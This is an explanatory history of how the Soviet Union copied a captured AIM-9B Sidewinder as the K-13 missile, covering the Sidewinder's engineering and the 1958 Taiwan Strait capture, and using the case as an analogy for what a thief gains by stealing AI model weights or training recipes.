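# The Soviet K-13: how a captured Sidewinder missile was copied, and what it tells us about stolen AI models

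## What was the K-13, and why compare it with an AI model?

The K-13 was a short-range, heat-seeking air-to-air missile that Soviet engineers modelled on the American AIM-9B Sidewinder. NATO called it the AA-2 Atoll. In September 1958, during fighting over the Taiwan Strait, a Taiwanese pilot fired a Sidewinder into a Chinese MiG-17. The warhead failed to explode, the Chinese pilot landed with the missile lodged in his aircraft, and the Soviet Union obtained the missile from China. Ivan Toropov's design bureau in Moscow, OKB-134, then developed a missile with the same layout and main dimensions. Test launches began in March 1959 and mass production in February 1960, according to missilery.info, a reference site on missiles.

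The K-13 went into small-scale production in 1960 but was soon replaced by an upgrade, the K-13A, with a new power source and a longer range, according to valka.cz's *R-3 / R-13*. The Soviet air force accepted the K-13A in March 1962 under the name R-3S. Soviet factories built this version in large numbers, and air forces from Cuba to Vietnam flew with missiles from the K-13 family for decades.

An AI model, too, is a finished product that a rival could steal without getting the people who built it, and AI companies spend heavily to prevent this. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, estimated in an interview for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he spent almost half his working time protecting "that one file". The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Little is publicly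 known about how a rival state would use such a file. The K-13 is an older case of the same general kind, with a known outcome, in which a state got a rival's finished product without the drawings and tried to use it.

### Guns, rockets and the K-5

For most of the 1950s, a fighter pilot shot down another aircraft by getting close behind it and firing guns. Aviation History's *Fox Two!* (2013) points out that the machine guns on Taiwan's F-86 Sabres had hardly changed since the first fighters. The MiG-17 flew higher and faster than the Sabre. TWZ's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait* reports that Taiwanese pilots often could not get within gun range of one, which is why the United States rushed Sidewinders to the island.

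Both superpowers had been looking for a better weapon than guns, mainly for use against bombers. One American answer was the unguided rocket. The F-94C interceptor carried 48 of them and no guns. The Soviet answer was the K-5, the country's first guided air-to-air missile, which entered service in 1956 as the RS-1U. Placha Hetman (2020), in *RS-2 guided missile*, traces it to a design department of 1948 and a small group that began work on an air-to-air missile in 1951. In March 1955 the developers tested the complete system on a remotely controlled Tu-4 bomber, a Soviet copy of an American aircraft.

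The K-5 was a "beam rider". An attack with it went roughly as follows:

1. Controllers on the ground directed the pilot towards the target, and he searched for it with the radar in his fighter's nose. The radar could pick up something the size of a bomber at 6 to 10 km.
2. He pointed a narrow radar beam at the target and launched from 2 to 3 km behind it.
3. The missile flew into the beam. A receiver in its tail picked up the radar signal, and the control system steered the missile so as to keep it inside the beam.
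4. The pilot held the beam on the target until the missile hit or missed.

While the missile flew, the pilot had to keep his radar on the target, so he could not turn away to defend himself. A target that manoeuvred hard could escape. The missile destroyed itself 13 to 23 seconds after launch, which is a long time to fly predictably in a fight between jets. The RS-1U worked only when the fighter was between 5,000 and 10,000 metres up, because reflections from the ground confused the guidance lower down and the motor lost thrust higher up. An improved version, the RS-2U of 1957, lowered the minimum height to 1,500 metres. The MiG-17s that carried the first K-5s had four missiles each and no guns, so a pilot who had fired all four was unarmed.

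Soviet engineers still had a useful starting point. By the time the Sidewinder reached Moscow, Soviet industry had designed a small solid-fuel missile with a warhead and a proximity fuse (which sets off the warhead near the target, without a direct hit), fitted it to fighters and built thousands of them, so the men who took the American missile apart already knew what most of its parts were for.

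### Why heat-seeking was a large change

The K-5 took its steering information from the fighter that launched it, while the Sidewinder got it from the target's heat. A jet engine's exhaust is much hotter than the sky behind it, and a detector in the missile's nose, called the seeker, can measure the direction the heat comes from. The missile then turns towards it without further help from the fighter.

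Because the missile steered itself, the pilot had much less to do. When the seeker picked up a target, he heard what Smithsonian Magazine describes as a growl in his headset, and he fired. He could then break away, attack another target or watch the result. The fighter also no longer needed a guidance radar, which mattered a good deal to William McLean, who led the Sidewinder's development at the US Navy's test station at China Lake, California. Young (2021), in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*, recounts that McLean objected to radar-guided missiles because they needed complex electronics aboard the fighter, which made it bigger and slower. Almost any winged aircraft could carry the Sidewinder.

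Soviet designers, by contrast, had treated a missile as a small unmanned aircraft that somebody must control from outside. *R-3, R-13M guided missile*, a 2020 article, blames this habit for missiles that were heavy, complex and expensive. The complexity is easy to accept, but the weight is less so, because the RS-2US, a later K-5, weighed 82.7 kg and the R-3S weighed 75.3 kg, only about nine percent less. The K-13's main advantage was that it demanded less of the aircraft and less of the pilot's attention.

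The change was also narrower than it looked in 1958. According to missilery.info, the R-3S could attack only from behind, and cloud and rain weakened the heat signal. The pilot had to point his whole aircraft within a few degrees of the target, much as he would with guns, and he could not launch while turning harder than 2 g, which is a gentle turn for a fighter. The American original had the same limits. Young gives a kill rate of around 60 percent for the Sidewinder's early tests and first combat, and of roughly 10 to 15 percent by the end of Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign over North Vietnam that ended in 1968. Over Taiwan the missile had been used at high altitude, against a cold and clear sky, and against pilots who had never heard of it. Even with these faults, the missile gave an ordinary fighter a shot it had not had before, and it required far less of the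 fighter than the K-5 did.

### What "copying" can mean

People use the word "copy" for several different things, and the K-13 is hard to judge without separating them.

The Sidewinder in the MiG-17 was a *captured artifact*, a finished object that one side takes from a rival without its drawings, tools or makers.

*Know-how* is the knowledge people need to make or improve a thing. Much of it is in engineers' heads and factory routines, so nobody can learn it just by examining the object. The K-5 is a good example, even though no theft was involved. The plant that built it was making a Soviet design for a Soviet customer, so nobody was hiding anything from the plant, but it had never made missiles before. Placha Hetman describes a difficult start to production and hundreds of RS-1Us that the plant never finished.

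An engineer working from a captured artifact has to decide how to make each part. A *direct copy* reproduces a part in its original form and material, as a Soviet tail fin with the outline and alloy of the American fin would. A *functional substitute* is a part of the copier's own design that does the job of one the copier could not reproduce. The usual example is the K-13's rocket motor, which burned a nitroglycerin-based charge and which missilery.info lists among the differences from the Sidewinder. One missile can contain both kinds of part, so whether it was a copy may depend on whether you look at the tail or the nose.

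*Licensed production* is manufacture with the owner's permission, and normally with the owner's drawings and advice. A licensed factory gets some of the know-how along with the design, while a copier working from a captured artifact has to work it out alone. China, India and Romania all set up licensed production of missiles in the K-13 family.

*Model weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an AI model behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software and hardware. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model, so anyone with a large enough computer can download and run it.

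A *training recipe* is the data, algorithms, settings and experience that a developer used to produce the weights. DeepSeek gave the computing cost of V3's final training run as $5.6 million. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, points out that this figure left out the earlier research and the trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The lessons of those trials are part of the recipe. The study also notes that weights can reveal some of the algorithmic ideas behind them, so a skilled engineer who examines the weights may learn some of these lessons, but not the whole recipe.

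### The two claims

Anyone who uses the K-13 to think about stolen AI models relies on two claims, one about history and one about the analogy.

The historical claim is that the copy was fast and faithful. *R-3, R-13M guided missile* describes the work at OKB-134 as very fast and says the new missile entered service within two years. Whether that is right depends partly on which milestone is counted. Production began in February 1960, about sixteen months after the fighting over the strait, but the air force did not accept the R-3S, the version it really used, until almost three and a half years after the fighting. The K-5 took about five years from the first small team to service, but it was a first attempt at a guided air-to-air missile, so it is a generous standard.

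"Faithful" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the K-13 had the same shape and size as the Sidewinder, that the parts inside were direct copies, or that it performed equally well. According to missilery.info, the K-13 copied the Sidewinder's design and main dimensions but had a heavier warhead and a different motor charge, so it was faithful in one sense but not in another.

The analogy rests on the claim that a small, complete object like a missile resembles stolen weights more closely than a bomber or a jet engine does. The Soviet Union also copied an American bomber, as the Tu-4, and a British jet engine, the Nene, and writers on technology theft could also use either of those as the comparison. But a bomber is an enormous assembly that depends on crews, airfields and spare parts, and an engine is useless until someone designs an aircraft around it. A missile is complete, and it works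 once it is mounted on an existing fighter and a few wires are connected. Similarly, weights already contain the result of the training, and the holder needs only hardware and software to use them.

An obvious difficulty with the comparison is that a missile is much harder to copy than a weights file. A missile can be fired only once, so whoever captures one has to learn to build more before it is of any military use, and most of the K-13's story is about that learning. A weights file can be duplicated in minutes at almost no cost. The missile may therefore resemble weights as an object, while the work of copying it resembles nothing that a thief of weights would have to do. In that case, we could still learn from the K-13 what engineers gain by taking apart a rival's product, but much less about how quickly a thief could put stolen weights to use.

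### Why the answer matters

The two claims bear on what a thief gains by stealing a model's weights. A 2024 RAND report on protecting weights called them an AI company's "crown jewels", because they embody large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and because a thief could abuse them almost without restraint. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish this from what a thief gains by stealing the ideas behind a model. A thief with the weights can run and adapt the model immediately without doing any research, while a thief with only the ideas has nothing to run yet but can apply them to every model they train afterwards.

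Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more helpful. A rival that obtained the method before its inventors published it would not have gained a usable model, but would have improved every language model it trained afterwards. However, ideas of this kind are of little use to a thief who lacks the computers, data and engineers to apply them.

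So it matters whether a captured object also helps its captor gain the know-how behind it. If Soviet engineers got little from the Sidewinder beyond a 1950s missile, that would be weak evidence, from one case, that someone who steals a model's weights gets only that model, which will become outdated as its developer builds better ones. AI models do so quickly. The RAND researchers cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. If copying the Sidewinder instead taught Soviet engineers to design better missiles of their own, the loss from stolen weights could outlast the model.

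Companies already have to decide how well to protect their model weights and how well to protect their algorithmic ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for the ideas, to go with RAND's five for weights. They accept that a company might sensibly keep its weights at the fourth level and its ideas at the second if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. How safe that arrangement is depends on how much a thief could do with the weights alone, and on how much of the recipe a good engineer could recover from them.

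## How did the AIM-9B Sidewinder work?

Much of the AIM-9B's design was open to view, so an engineer could learn a lot from a captured one. The missile was a tube 2.8 metres long and five inches (127 mm) across, and it weighed about 70 kg. From nose to tail, it consisted of the seeker, the steering fins with their electronics and power supply, the warhead, the proximity fuse and the rocket motor. Following one shot is the easiest way to see what each part did. Suppose a fighter is 2 km behind a bomber, high up on a clear day, with a Sidewinder under its wing.

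### From a hot tailpipe to a tone

A dish-shaped mirror behind a glass dome in the missile's nose collects infrared radiation, and a smaller mirror directs it towards a lead sulphide detector. Infrared radiation lowers the detector's electrical resistance, so a change in the radiation produces a change in voltage.

An uncooled lead sulphide detector responds only to wavelengths up to about 3 micrometres. The wavelength at which a surface radiates most strongly, in micrometres, is roughly 2,900 divided by its temperature in kelvin. *History of the Electro-Optical Guided Missiles* (Hpasp, 2016), an anonymously edited compilation that cites its sources, gives the temperature of the metal inside a jet engine as 1,000 to 2,000 kelvin. Its radiation therefore peaks between about 1.5 and 2.9 micrometres, within the detector's range. The bomber's cold skin, at perhaps 250 kelvin, radiates mostly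 around 12 micrometres, far beyond that range.

The detector measures how much radiation arrives but gives no direction. The Sidewinder got the direction from a reticle, a patterned disc that sat where the mirrors formed their image. The disc and mirrors spun together 70 times a second, a figure from Kopp (1994), in *The Sidewinder Story*. A simple reticle works like this:

1. One half of the disc carries alternating clear and opaque spokes. The other half is an even grey that lets half the light through.
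2. The bomber's tailpipe forms a tiny bright spot on the disc. While the spokes sweep across the spot they chop the light, and the detector's voltage flickers. While the grey half passes, the voltage stays level.
3. Each turn of the disc therefore produces one burst of flicker. If the spot lies above the centre, the burst comes at one moment in the turn; if it lies to the side, the burst comes a quarter of a turn away from that. The timing of the burst gives the direction of the target.
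4. When the spot sits exactly at the centre, the bursts vanish, which means that the seeker is pointing straight at the target.

In Hpasp's example the spoked half has five pairs of clear and opaque spokes, which at the Sidewinder's spin speed would give a flicker of 700 cycles a second. A filter in the electronics passes signals near that frequency and blocks the rest, which removes most of the signal from the sky. A bright cloud covers many spokes at once, so the amount of its light that gets through barely changes. Long, straight cloud edges are harder to filter out, and a chequered disc suppresses them better than plain spokes. The Sidewinder had a cross-hatched pattern for this purpose, according to steve.blog's *the first aim 9b sidewinder heat seeking missile head* (2023), a post by the owner of the guidance unit with serial number 1.

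The pilot needs to know when the seeker has picked up the bomber. On early flights, test pilots had to watch a small voltmeter in the cockpit, as Smithsonian magazine's *Sidewinder* recounts. The engineers then ran one more wire to the missile and fed the signal into the pilot's headset, producing the Sidewinder's growl.

### Leaving the aircraft

The pilot heard the growl, judged the distance and fired. The best stage-by-stage account of what happened next is missilery.info's description of the Soviet R-3S. Pressing the button lit the gas generator and then the rocket motor. Explosive cutters severed the cables to the aircraft, so no plugs had to pull free, which would have delayed the missile. The control system switched on 0.5 to 0.7 seconds after the missile left its rail.

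The gas generator was a small block of solid fuel that burned to produce hot gas. The gas powered both the steering fins and the electronics, so the missile carried no battery that could go flat in storage. The gas lasted about 20 seconds, after which the missile could not steer.

The motor burned for only 2.2 seconds, and the missile coasted for the rest of the flight. Hpasp gives the motor's thrust as 17.5 kilonewtons and the missile's speed gain over the fighter as Mach 1.7, which is about 500 metres per second at high altitude. These figures fit Kopp's total impulse of 8,200 pound-seconds. Dividing that impulse by the missile's mass gives a speed gain of about 520 metres per second, before allowing for drag and burnt fuel.

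A missile that rolls quickly about its long axis is hard to steer, because "up" has become "left" by the time the fins respond. Most missiles of the day controlled roll with gyroscopes and extra circuits. The Sidewinder used rollerons, an idea from a technician named Sidney Crockett. Each of the four tail fins had a small hinged flap holding a metal wheel with notches in its rim. The passing air spun the wheels, at 40,000 to 60,000 revolutions a minute on the Soviet version. A wheel spinning that fast resists any tilting of its axle. When the missile began to roll, it tilted the axles, and the wheels swung their flaps into the airstream in the direction that opposed the roll.

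A test for the US Air Force gave some idea of how much the rollerons mattered. According to *Sidewinder* (*Invention & Technology*, 1989), co-written by Howard Wilcox, who ran the project after McLean, six aircraft fired Sidewinders at target rockets from 50,000 feet. The pilots reported that every missile had homed in on its target. Months later, photographs showed that every one had gone astray, because the missiles had flown without their rollerons and were unstable in the thin air. By then the Air Force had written its formal requirements for the Sidewinder.

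### Steering to a collision

The simplest way to chase a bomber is to keep pointing at it, but a missile that does this ends up in a tail chase, with its sharpest turns at the very end. The Sidewinder steered for the place where the bomber was going to be. The rule, called proportional navigation, comes from an old observation by sailors. If another ship stays at the same bearing and keeps getting bigger, the two ships will collide. A missile is therefore on course to hit when the line of sight, the imaginary line from missile to target, does not turn. If the line does turn, the missile should turn the same way, faster, until it stops. As a formula:

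commanded acceleration = N × closing speed × rate of turn of the line of sight

The acceleration is sideways, across the line of sight. N is a constant that designers usually set between 3 and 5. Suppose the missile is 2,000 metres from the bomber and closing at 500 metres per second, so four seconds remain. The bomber has changed course a little and now drifts across the line of sight at 35 metres per second, so the line of sight turns at 35 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0175 radians per second, or one degree per second. Without correcting its course, the missile would miss by 35 × 4 = 140 metres. With N = 4, the rule gives an acceleration of 4 × 500 × 0.0175 = 35 metres per second squared, or about 3.6 g. According to Hpasp, the Sidewinder could manage at most 12 g.

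If the bomber then flies straight and the closing speed holds steady, the correction dies away:

| Time | Distance left | Turn rate of the line of sight | Commanded acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2,000 m | 1.0° per second | 3.6 g |
| 1 s | 1,500 m | 0.56° per second | 2.0 g |
| 2 s | 1,000 m | 0.25° per second | 0.9 g |
| 3 s | 500 m | 0.06° per second | 0.2 g |

The missile does most of its turning early and needs to turn little as it reaches the target. Test firings showed that this kind of homing stays stable near the end of the flight, although some experts had predicted it would not.

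To use the formula, the missile needs the rate at which the line of sight turns. The Sidewinder had no computer and got this rate from the way its seeker followed the target. A modern designer might instead measure the target's direction many times a second and have a computer calculate the change.

The mirrors and reticle were fixed to a permanent magnet, and the whole assembly spun as a gyroscope. A gyroscope keeps pointing in the same direction in space however the missile around it moves, unless a torque (a turning force) acts on it. It then swings at a rate equal to the torque divided by its angular momentum. The assembly spun at a constant speed, so its angular momentum was constant and its rate of swing was proportional to the torque.

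The push came from coils around the magnet. When the bomber moved off the seeker's axis, the bursts of flicker returned, and the electronics sent a matching current through the coils, which swung the gyroscope back towards the bomber. The coils had to keep pushing as long as the line of sight kept turning, and push harder the faster it turned, so the current in them was a measure of the turn rate. The electronics amplified the same signal and sent it to the fins. Another set of coils sensed the spinning magnet's position relative to the missile's body and directed the signal to the correct pair of fins, whichever way up the missile was.

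The Sidewinder did not measure its closing speed, so it followed the formula only approximately. In the example, it accelerates at 35 metres per second squared when the turn rate is 0.0175 radians per second, a ratio of 2,000. If that ratio stays fixed, N is 5 at a closing speed of 400 metres per second and 3.3 at 600. Both values work because, against a target flying straight, the turn rate falls towards zero whenever N is above 2.

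### Fins without an autopilot

A fin turned to a given angle produces much more force in thick air than in thin air, and more at high speed than at low speed. At 10 km the air is about a third as dense as at sea level, so turning the fins by five degrees would turn the missile much less sharply there. Designers usually corrected for these differences with an autopilot, which measured how hard the missile was turning and adjusted the fins.

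McLean, who mostly worked on this part of the missile himself, made the seeker's signal set the torque on each fin instead of its angle. Gas pushed on the fin, which turned until the air pushed back equally hard, so it turned further in thin air than in thick air. The air's resistance to the fin and the sideways force on the missile both grow in proportion to air density, the square of speed and the angle of the fin. The same torque therefore gave roughly the same sideways force at any height or speed. The team liked to call the missile "independent of aerodynamics". McLean claimed that with a good enough servo (the mechanism that moves the fins) "you could fly a barn door", and he proposed plain rectangular fins. His aerodynamicist, Lee Jagiello, eventually persuaded him to use swept ones.

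### The end of the flight

Young explains that McLean relied on the proximity fuse to make up for the small warhead. The fuse was another infrared sensor, which set off the warhead when the missile passed close to the bomber's hot exhaust. The warhead then threw out fragments. In tests against small heat sources on the wing tips of drones, Wilcox estimated that the missiles missed by an inch or two on average. Over Vietnam, the missiles that hit usually flew up the tailpipe.

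### McLean's team at China Lake

McLean was a physicist who came to China Lake, in the Mojave Desert, after the war. In 1946 he was working on sights for unguided rockets, and he concluded that no sight could make them hit an aircraft that swerved after launch, so the weapon would have to guide itself. A radar was too big for the nose of a rocket, but an infrared detector was about the size of a dime.

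Most missile designers had rejected infrared because it did not work through cloud and the Navy and Air Force wanted all-weather missiles. McLean argued that bombers would attack from above 20,000 feet, where clouds are few, and that a missile working 90 percent of the time was better than one too complicated to work reliably. His reasoning was sound for bombers, but less so for the fighters that American pilots later met at low altitude over Vietnam.

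Before McLean, German engineers had built an infrared device called Madrid for a wartime missile, the Enzian. According to MAPS Air Museum's *AIM 9 Sidewinder* (2024), McLean improved on Madrid by replacing its steered mirror with one that spun around a shaft along the missile's axis. He encouraged work on five seeker designs in parallel and picked the one whose gyroscope was unaffected by the missile's roll.

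Much of the missile's simplicity came from McLean treating it as ammunition, which a ship stores for months and then fires, while other designers treated missiles as small aircraft that mechanics look after. For example, he put the steering fins at the front, next to the seeker, because fins at the back would have needed electrical connectors along the missile, and connectors wear out. *Falklands 1982*, an article on the missile's later use, quotes McLean as saying that he spent "nearly three years" just considering possibilities for the design.

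Sources count the parts differently:

- Invention & Technology gives seven vacuum tubes (the glass amplifying valves that came before transistors) and about two dozen moving parts.
- The blog post by the owner of unit number 1 gives 14 tubes and 24 moving parts.
- Hpasp, citing a book by the sociologist Ron Westrum, also gives 14 tubes but adds that only nine worked during flight.
- Tom Amlie, who worked on the missile as a young Navy officer, told Smithsonian magazine that in flight it had seven tubes and five moving parts.

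The Sidewinder probably had 14 tubes and about 24 moving parts in all, with roughly half of the tubes working in flight. The rival Falcon, which Hughes Aircraft built for the Air Force, had dozens of tubes. At a contest between the two in New Mexico, the Air Force showed its visitors a wall of Falcon test equipment forty feet long, while the Sidewinder team had asked for a flashlight and a small multimeter.

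Development took about nine years, or five from the first proper funding. McLean began designing the seeker in 1947 and proposed a "heat-homing rocket" to his managers in 1949. He worked without a Navy requirement, using money meant for fuses and the station's own funds, until an admiral backed him in 1951 and the first instalment of three million dollars arrived. The Navy received the missile at the start of 1956.

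The team was small only in the early years. Westrum counts fewer than 25 people at the start, but by 1953 more than 200 at China Lake were working on the missile, and about as many again at other laboratories and contractors. The first 12 shots missed. Wilcox then had two identical missiles prepared with special care. The first failed, and its radio data showed that it had lost the target when the motor burned out, probably because pins holding part of the gyroscope mechanism had snapped under the acceleration. The engineers fitted stronger pins to the other missile, and on 11 September 1953 it passed within six inches of its target drone according to Invention & Technology, or within two feet according to Smithsonian magazine.

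### The limits of the design

The design choices that made the AIM-9B simple also limited it. Its uncooled lead sulphide detector could sense only very hot metal, and a jet engine's hot metal is visible only from behind. The Ault Report, a US Navy review of missile failures in Vietnam, put the usable zone at roughly 30 degrees either side of the target's tail.

The reticle blocked large, soft sources of heat and let small, sharp ones through. The sun is only about half a degree across in the sky, so it passed through the reticle like a very bright target. Kopp writes that the seeker very often locked on to the sun or to clouds, and the missile then flew on unguided. A pilot under attack could exploit this by turning towards the sun.

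The seeker could also track only targets that moved slowly across its view. Hpasp gives its maximum tracking rate as 8 degrees per second and Kopp as 11. A jet crossing the missile's path at 200 metres per second exceeds that rate within about 1,400 metres by Hpasp's figure, or about 1,000 by Kopp's. This made close shots at turning fighters hopeless. It also helps explain the 2 g launch limit, because a pilot who had to pull more than 2 g to keep his nose on the target was probably following one that turned too hard for the missile. Above 12 km the limit on the Soviet version fell to 1.6 g, because the missile turned less well in thin air.

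The AIM-9B's range depended heavily on height, because a coasting missile slows much sooner in dense air. Hpasp gives a maximum of 1.8 km at sea level and 10.6 km at an altitude of 15 km. These limits help to explain the low kill rate over Vietnam, where US Air Force Phantoms fired 175 Sidewinders between 1965 and 1968 and shot down 28 MiGs with them. Kopp also blames unreliable tubes and pilots trained to intercept bombers.

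### What an engineer could see, and what he could not

The table separates what an engineer could learn by taking an AIM-9B apart from the know-how that stayed in the factory.

| Part | Open to inspection | Hidden in the making |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors, magnet and reticle | The layout, the pattern and the position of the coils | How to balance and align the spinning parts |
| Lead sulphide detector | Its size, position and basic material | How to deposit and treat the material so that it is sensitive |
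| Electronics | The tubes and wiring, once the plastic around them is off | Which component values are critical |
| Steering fins | The torque principle, since nothing measures the fin's angle | Little |
| Rollerons | Everything about how they work | How well the wheels must be balanced |
| Gas generator | The shape of the fuel block and the path of the gas | The fuel's recipe, and how to make it burn evenly |
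| Rocket motor | The shape of the charge and the nozzle | How to mix and form the propellant without cracks |
| Fuse and warhead | The sensor's optics, the casing and the explosive | The fuse's detector and its trigger setting |

The mechanical ideas were the cleverest part of the missile and also the easiest to recover. A mechanic who spins a rolleron and tilts it can feel what it does. The details that are hard to recover are mostly chemical. A laboratory can identify lead sulphide in an afternoon, but the detector's sensitivity depends on how its maker grew the thin layer and exposed it to oxygen. The Americans had trouble with the chemistry too, even with their own drawings and suppliers. The detector behaved strangely under some conditions, and the gas generator's fuel burned properly on the bench but not in flight.

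Published documents would not have helped anyone copy the Sidewinder in the 1950s. *China Lake Patents*, by the hobbyist Clarke (2017), lists McLean's patent for the guided missile as issued in 1973, after a 16-year delay, and the patent for the fuse's optics as issued in 1971, after a similar delay. A copier had only the hardware to work from. He could measure the gyroscope's stronger pins and reproduce them exactly without learning that thinner ones had probably broken.

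## How did a Sidewinder fired over the Taiwan Strait reach Moscow?

The Soviet Union got a Sidewinder to examine because the United States had rushed the missile to Taiwan, an ally and the first foreign country to receive it. Taiwanese pilots lost at least one to mainland China about five weeks after the first delivery.

### The emergency delivery

In 1958 the Nationalist government on Taiwan, which had lost the Chinese civil war in 1949, still held several small islands within about ten miles of the mainland. That summer the Chinese air force moved fighters to empty airfields across the strait. *Air Operations in the Taiwan Crisis of 1958* (Van Staaveren, 1962), an official US Air Force history based on messages and unit records, puts their number at about 200, including MiG-17s. Between 23 June and 8 August Taiwan lost ten aircraft, seven of them in air combat.

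Early in August Taiwan asked for more Sabres and for Sidewinders. On 15 August the American Joint Chiefs of Staff decided to keep Taiwan's air force "qualitatively superior" to China's. According to Alert 5, an aviation news site, a batch of missiles and launch rails arrived on 18 August. Five days later, Chinese guns fired more than 40,000 shells at the Kinmen islands, and the crisis began in earnest.

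The Sidewinder needed little from the aircraft that carried it, so it was fairly simple to fit to the Sabres. The operation was apparently codenamed Black Magic. According to TWZ, Taiwanese pilots may also have practised against American F-100s simulating MiG-17s. Van Staaveren writes that the Americans modified 20 Sabres, while some popular accounts give 100. The lower number is easier to believe, since only four of the Sabres in the first missile battle carried Sidewinders.

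Taiwan needed the missile less than it had seemed to in August. On 8 September, before anyone had fired a Sidewinder in combat, twelve Taiwanese Sabres met twelve Chinese MiG-17s and shot down seven. Van Staaveren writes that Chinese pilots let Sabres get on their tails, avoided hard turns and flew with poor teamwork, and he concludes that their air force had been "highly overrated". Over the whole crisis he counts 32 Chinese aircraft destroyed and four Taiwanese aircraft lost, and he mentions only four missile kills, all on 24 September.

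### The battle of 24 September

That morning a Taiwanese RF-84F reconnaissance jet set out to photograph the area around Wenzhou Bay, on the mainland coast. Eighteen Sabres went with it, and four of them carried two Sidewinders each.

Chinese patrols normally flew at 40,000 to 42,000 feet and Taiwanese ones at 35,000 to 37,000, so the MiG pilots could cruise above the Sabres and choose when to fight. The Sidewinder removed this advantage. In a Taiwanese account that the blogger Bayou Renaissance Man (2016) quotes in translation, the leading Sabres turned to follow a formation of MiG-17s, dived to gain speed, then climbed to 39,000 feet behind them. Li Shuyuan, the leader, and Qian Yiqiang each fired one missile, and two MiGs exploded at 10:38.

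Young puts the firing distance at a little more than a mile. The conditions were close to ideal for the missile. Another Taiwanese pilot, Fu Chunxian, scored two more hits before the remaining Chinese pilots understood what was happening and turned to fight. A second Chinese formation then joined in.

Alert 5 reports six missiles fired and four MiGs hit, with five more shot down by guns. Van Staaveren reports ten MiGs destroyed that day across three separate engagements, so the two totals may not conflict. Another claim, of 25 missile kills that day, cannot be right, because 32 aircraft were destroyed in the whole crisis. Seven of those were destroyed on 8 September and five on 10 October, which leaves 20 for all the other days, counting both gun and missile kills.

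The location of the battle mattered because near Wenzhou a missile that missed its target could land on Chinese soil instead of sinking in the strait, and a damaged MiG had only a short flight home. The American rules allowed Taiwan's pilots to fight in self-defence during patrols and reconnaissance flights, and the larger air battles tended to happen when Taiwan sent aircraft to photograph the coast or the mainland. The Sidewinder's first combat mission was one of these.

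### Which account of the capture is best supported?

Accounts of the unexploded missile in the Chinese fighter differ on several details, and the table lists those that are fairly easy to settle.

| Detail | Versions | Best supported |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Early 1958; 24 September; 28 September | 24 September. Taiwan had no Sidewinders before August, and American and Taiwanese accounts agree on a missile battle that day. |
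| Aircraft | MiG-15; MiG-17; J-5 | MiG-17. The J-5 is the Chinese-built version of the same aircraft. China also had MiG-15s in the area, but most of the fights involved MiG-17s. |
| Place | Near Kinmen; Wenzhou Bay | Wenzhou Bay. TWZ first placed the battle near Kinmen, then corrected this from a Chinese-language report. |

The date of 28 September is the hardest of these to dismiss. In that version, the missile lodged in the MiG during a second, similar fight four days after the first. Van Staaveren counts about 25 air engagements in the crisis and describes only the largest, so a smaller one on that day is quite possible. The rest of the story is the same with either date.

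The number of missiles the Chinese recovered is less certain. According to histories of the Soviet project, several Sidewinders missed and came down on Chinese territory, and searchers gathered almost all the parts of three. The battle of 24 September probably didn't leave that many. If Taiwanese pilots fired six missiles and four destroyed their targets, only two were left, including the one in the MiG. Either the three sets of parts included wreckage from missiles that had exploded, or pilots fired more Sidewinders on other days. The second is more likely, because an exploding warhead destroys much of the missile around it.

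There is also some reason to doubt that the missile lodged neatly in the fighter. A Sidewinder with its fuel spent weighed about 50 kg. If it struck at 400 metres per second faster than the MiG was flying, it would have delivered about as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, even if its warhead did not explode. A pilot could hardly have landed after that, so the missile must have hit a glancing blow or caught up slowly near the end of its flight, after losing most of its speed. Both are possible, but the common accounts leave out the pilot's name, his airfield and the reason the warhead failed.

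The evidence that Sidewinder hardware reached Moscow from China is much better than the evidence for this scene. Khrushchev described the negotiations for it, and Soviet accounts of the K-13 agree that the hardware came from China. The parts arrived with varying degrees of damage, as one would expect if many had fallen from the sky.

### Did Washington fear for the missile's secrets?

The principle of the Sidewinder was not secret at the time, although the details of its construction were, and Alert 5 calls it a top secret weapon. TIME's *The Heat Seeker*, published in the weeks after the battle, gave readers the missile's length and diameter and described its lead sulphide sensor. It also credited the Sidewinder with an estimated ten kills in one operation, more than twice the official figure. The magazine added that Taiwan had received an early model, although its general design was still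 in use.

There is surprisingly little sign that anyone in Washington worried in advance about losing a Sidewinder. The index to a U.S. State Department volume of documents on China for 1958 to 1960 has headings for arms supplies to Taiwan, convoy escorts, nuclear weapons and the risk that Taiwan would bomb the mainland, but none for the Sidewinder. The missing heading is weak evidence, because editors choose which documents to print, an indexer can pass over a brief remark, and the armed services may have discussed the risk in their own files. Still, if President Eisenhower or his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had argued over whether to expose the missile, the editors would probably have given it a heading.

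American conduct after the battle fits the same reading. Late in September the United States made Taiwan cut back its reconnaissance flights, and Van Staaveren says this was because flights so near the mainland were provocative. His account of the air war does not mention a captured missile, though he was writing four years after the battle for readers with access to secret material. Perhaps the Air Force did not know of the capture when he collected his sources in 1960. The capture was no longer a well-kept secret by July 1961, when Soviet pilots flew MiG-21s carrying K-13s at a public air display in Moscow.

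Washington was focused on a possible war over the islands, and losing a short-range missile was a small risk by comparison. Taiwan's pilots were going to fire some of their Sidewinders near the mainland whatever anyone decided about secrecy.

### The bargaining between Moscow and Beijing

The Soviet Union promised in August to support China's efforts to take Taiwan, and on 19 September Khrushchev warned Eisenhower that American actions threatened a world war. Despite this public support, the two governments were already quarrelling privately over technology.

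China wanted Soviet help with advanced weapons, and Moscow was willing to give a good deal of it. In spring 1957 Khrushchev decided to help China make an atomic bomb, and Soviet atomic scientists arrived that May. But according to the Wilson Center's *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958*, Soviet defence officials had orders not to show the Chinese working models of atomic weapons or of missile technology for warships, and Moscow declined to discuss building China an atomic-powered navy. Khrushchev flew to Beijing at the end of July 1958 for four days of secret talks with Mao.

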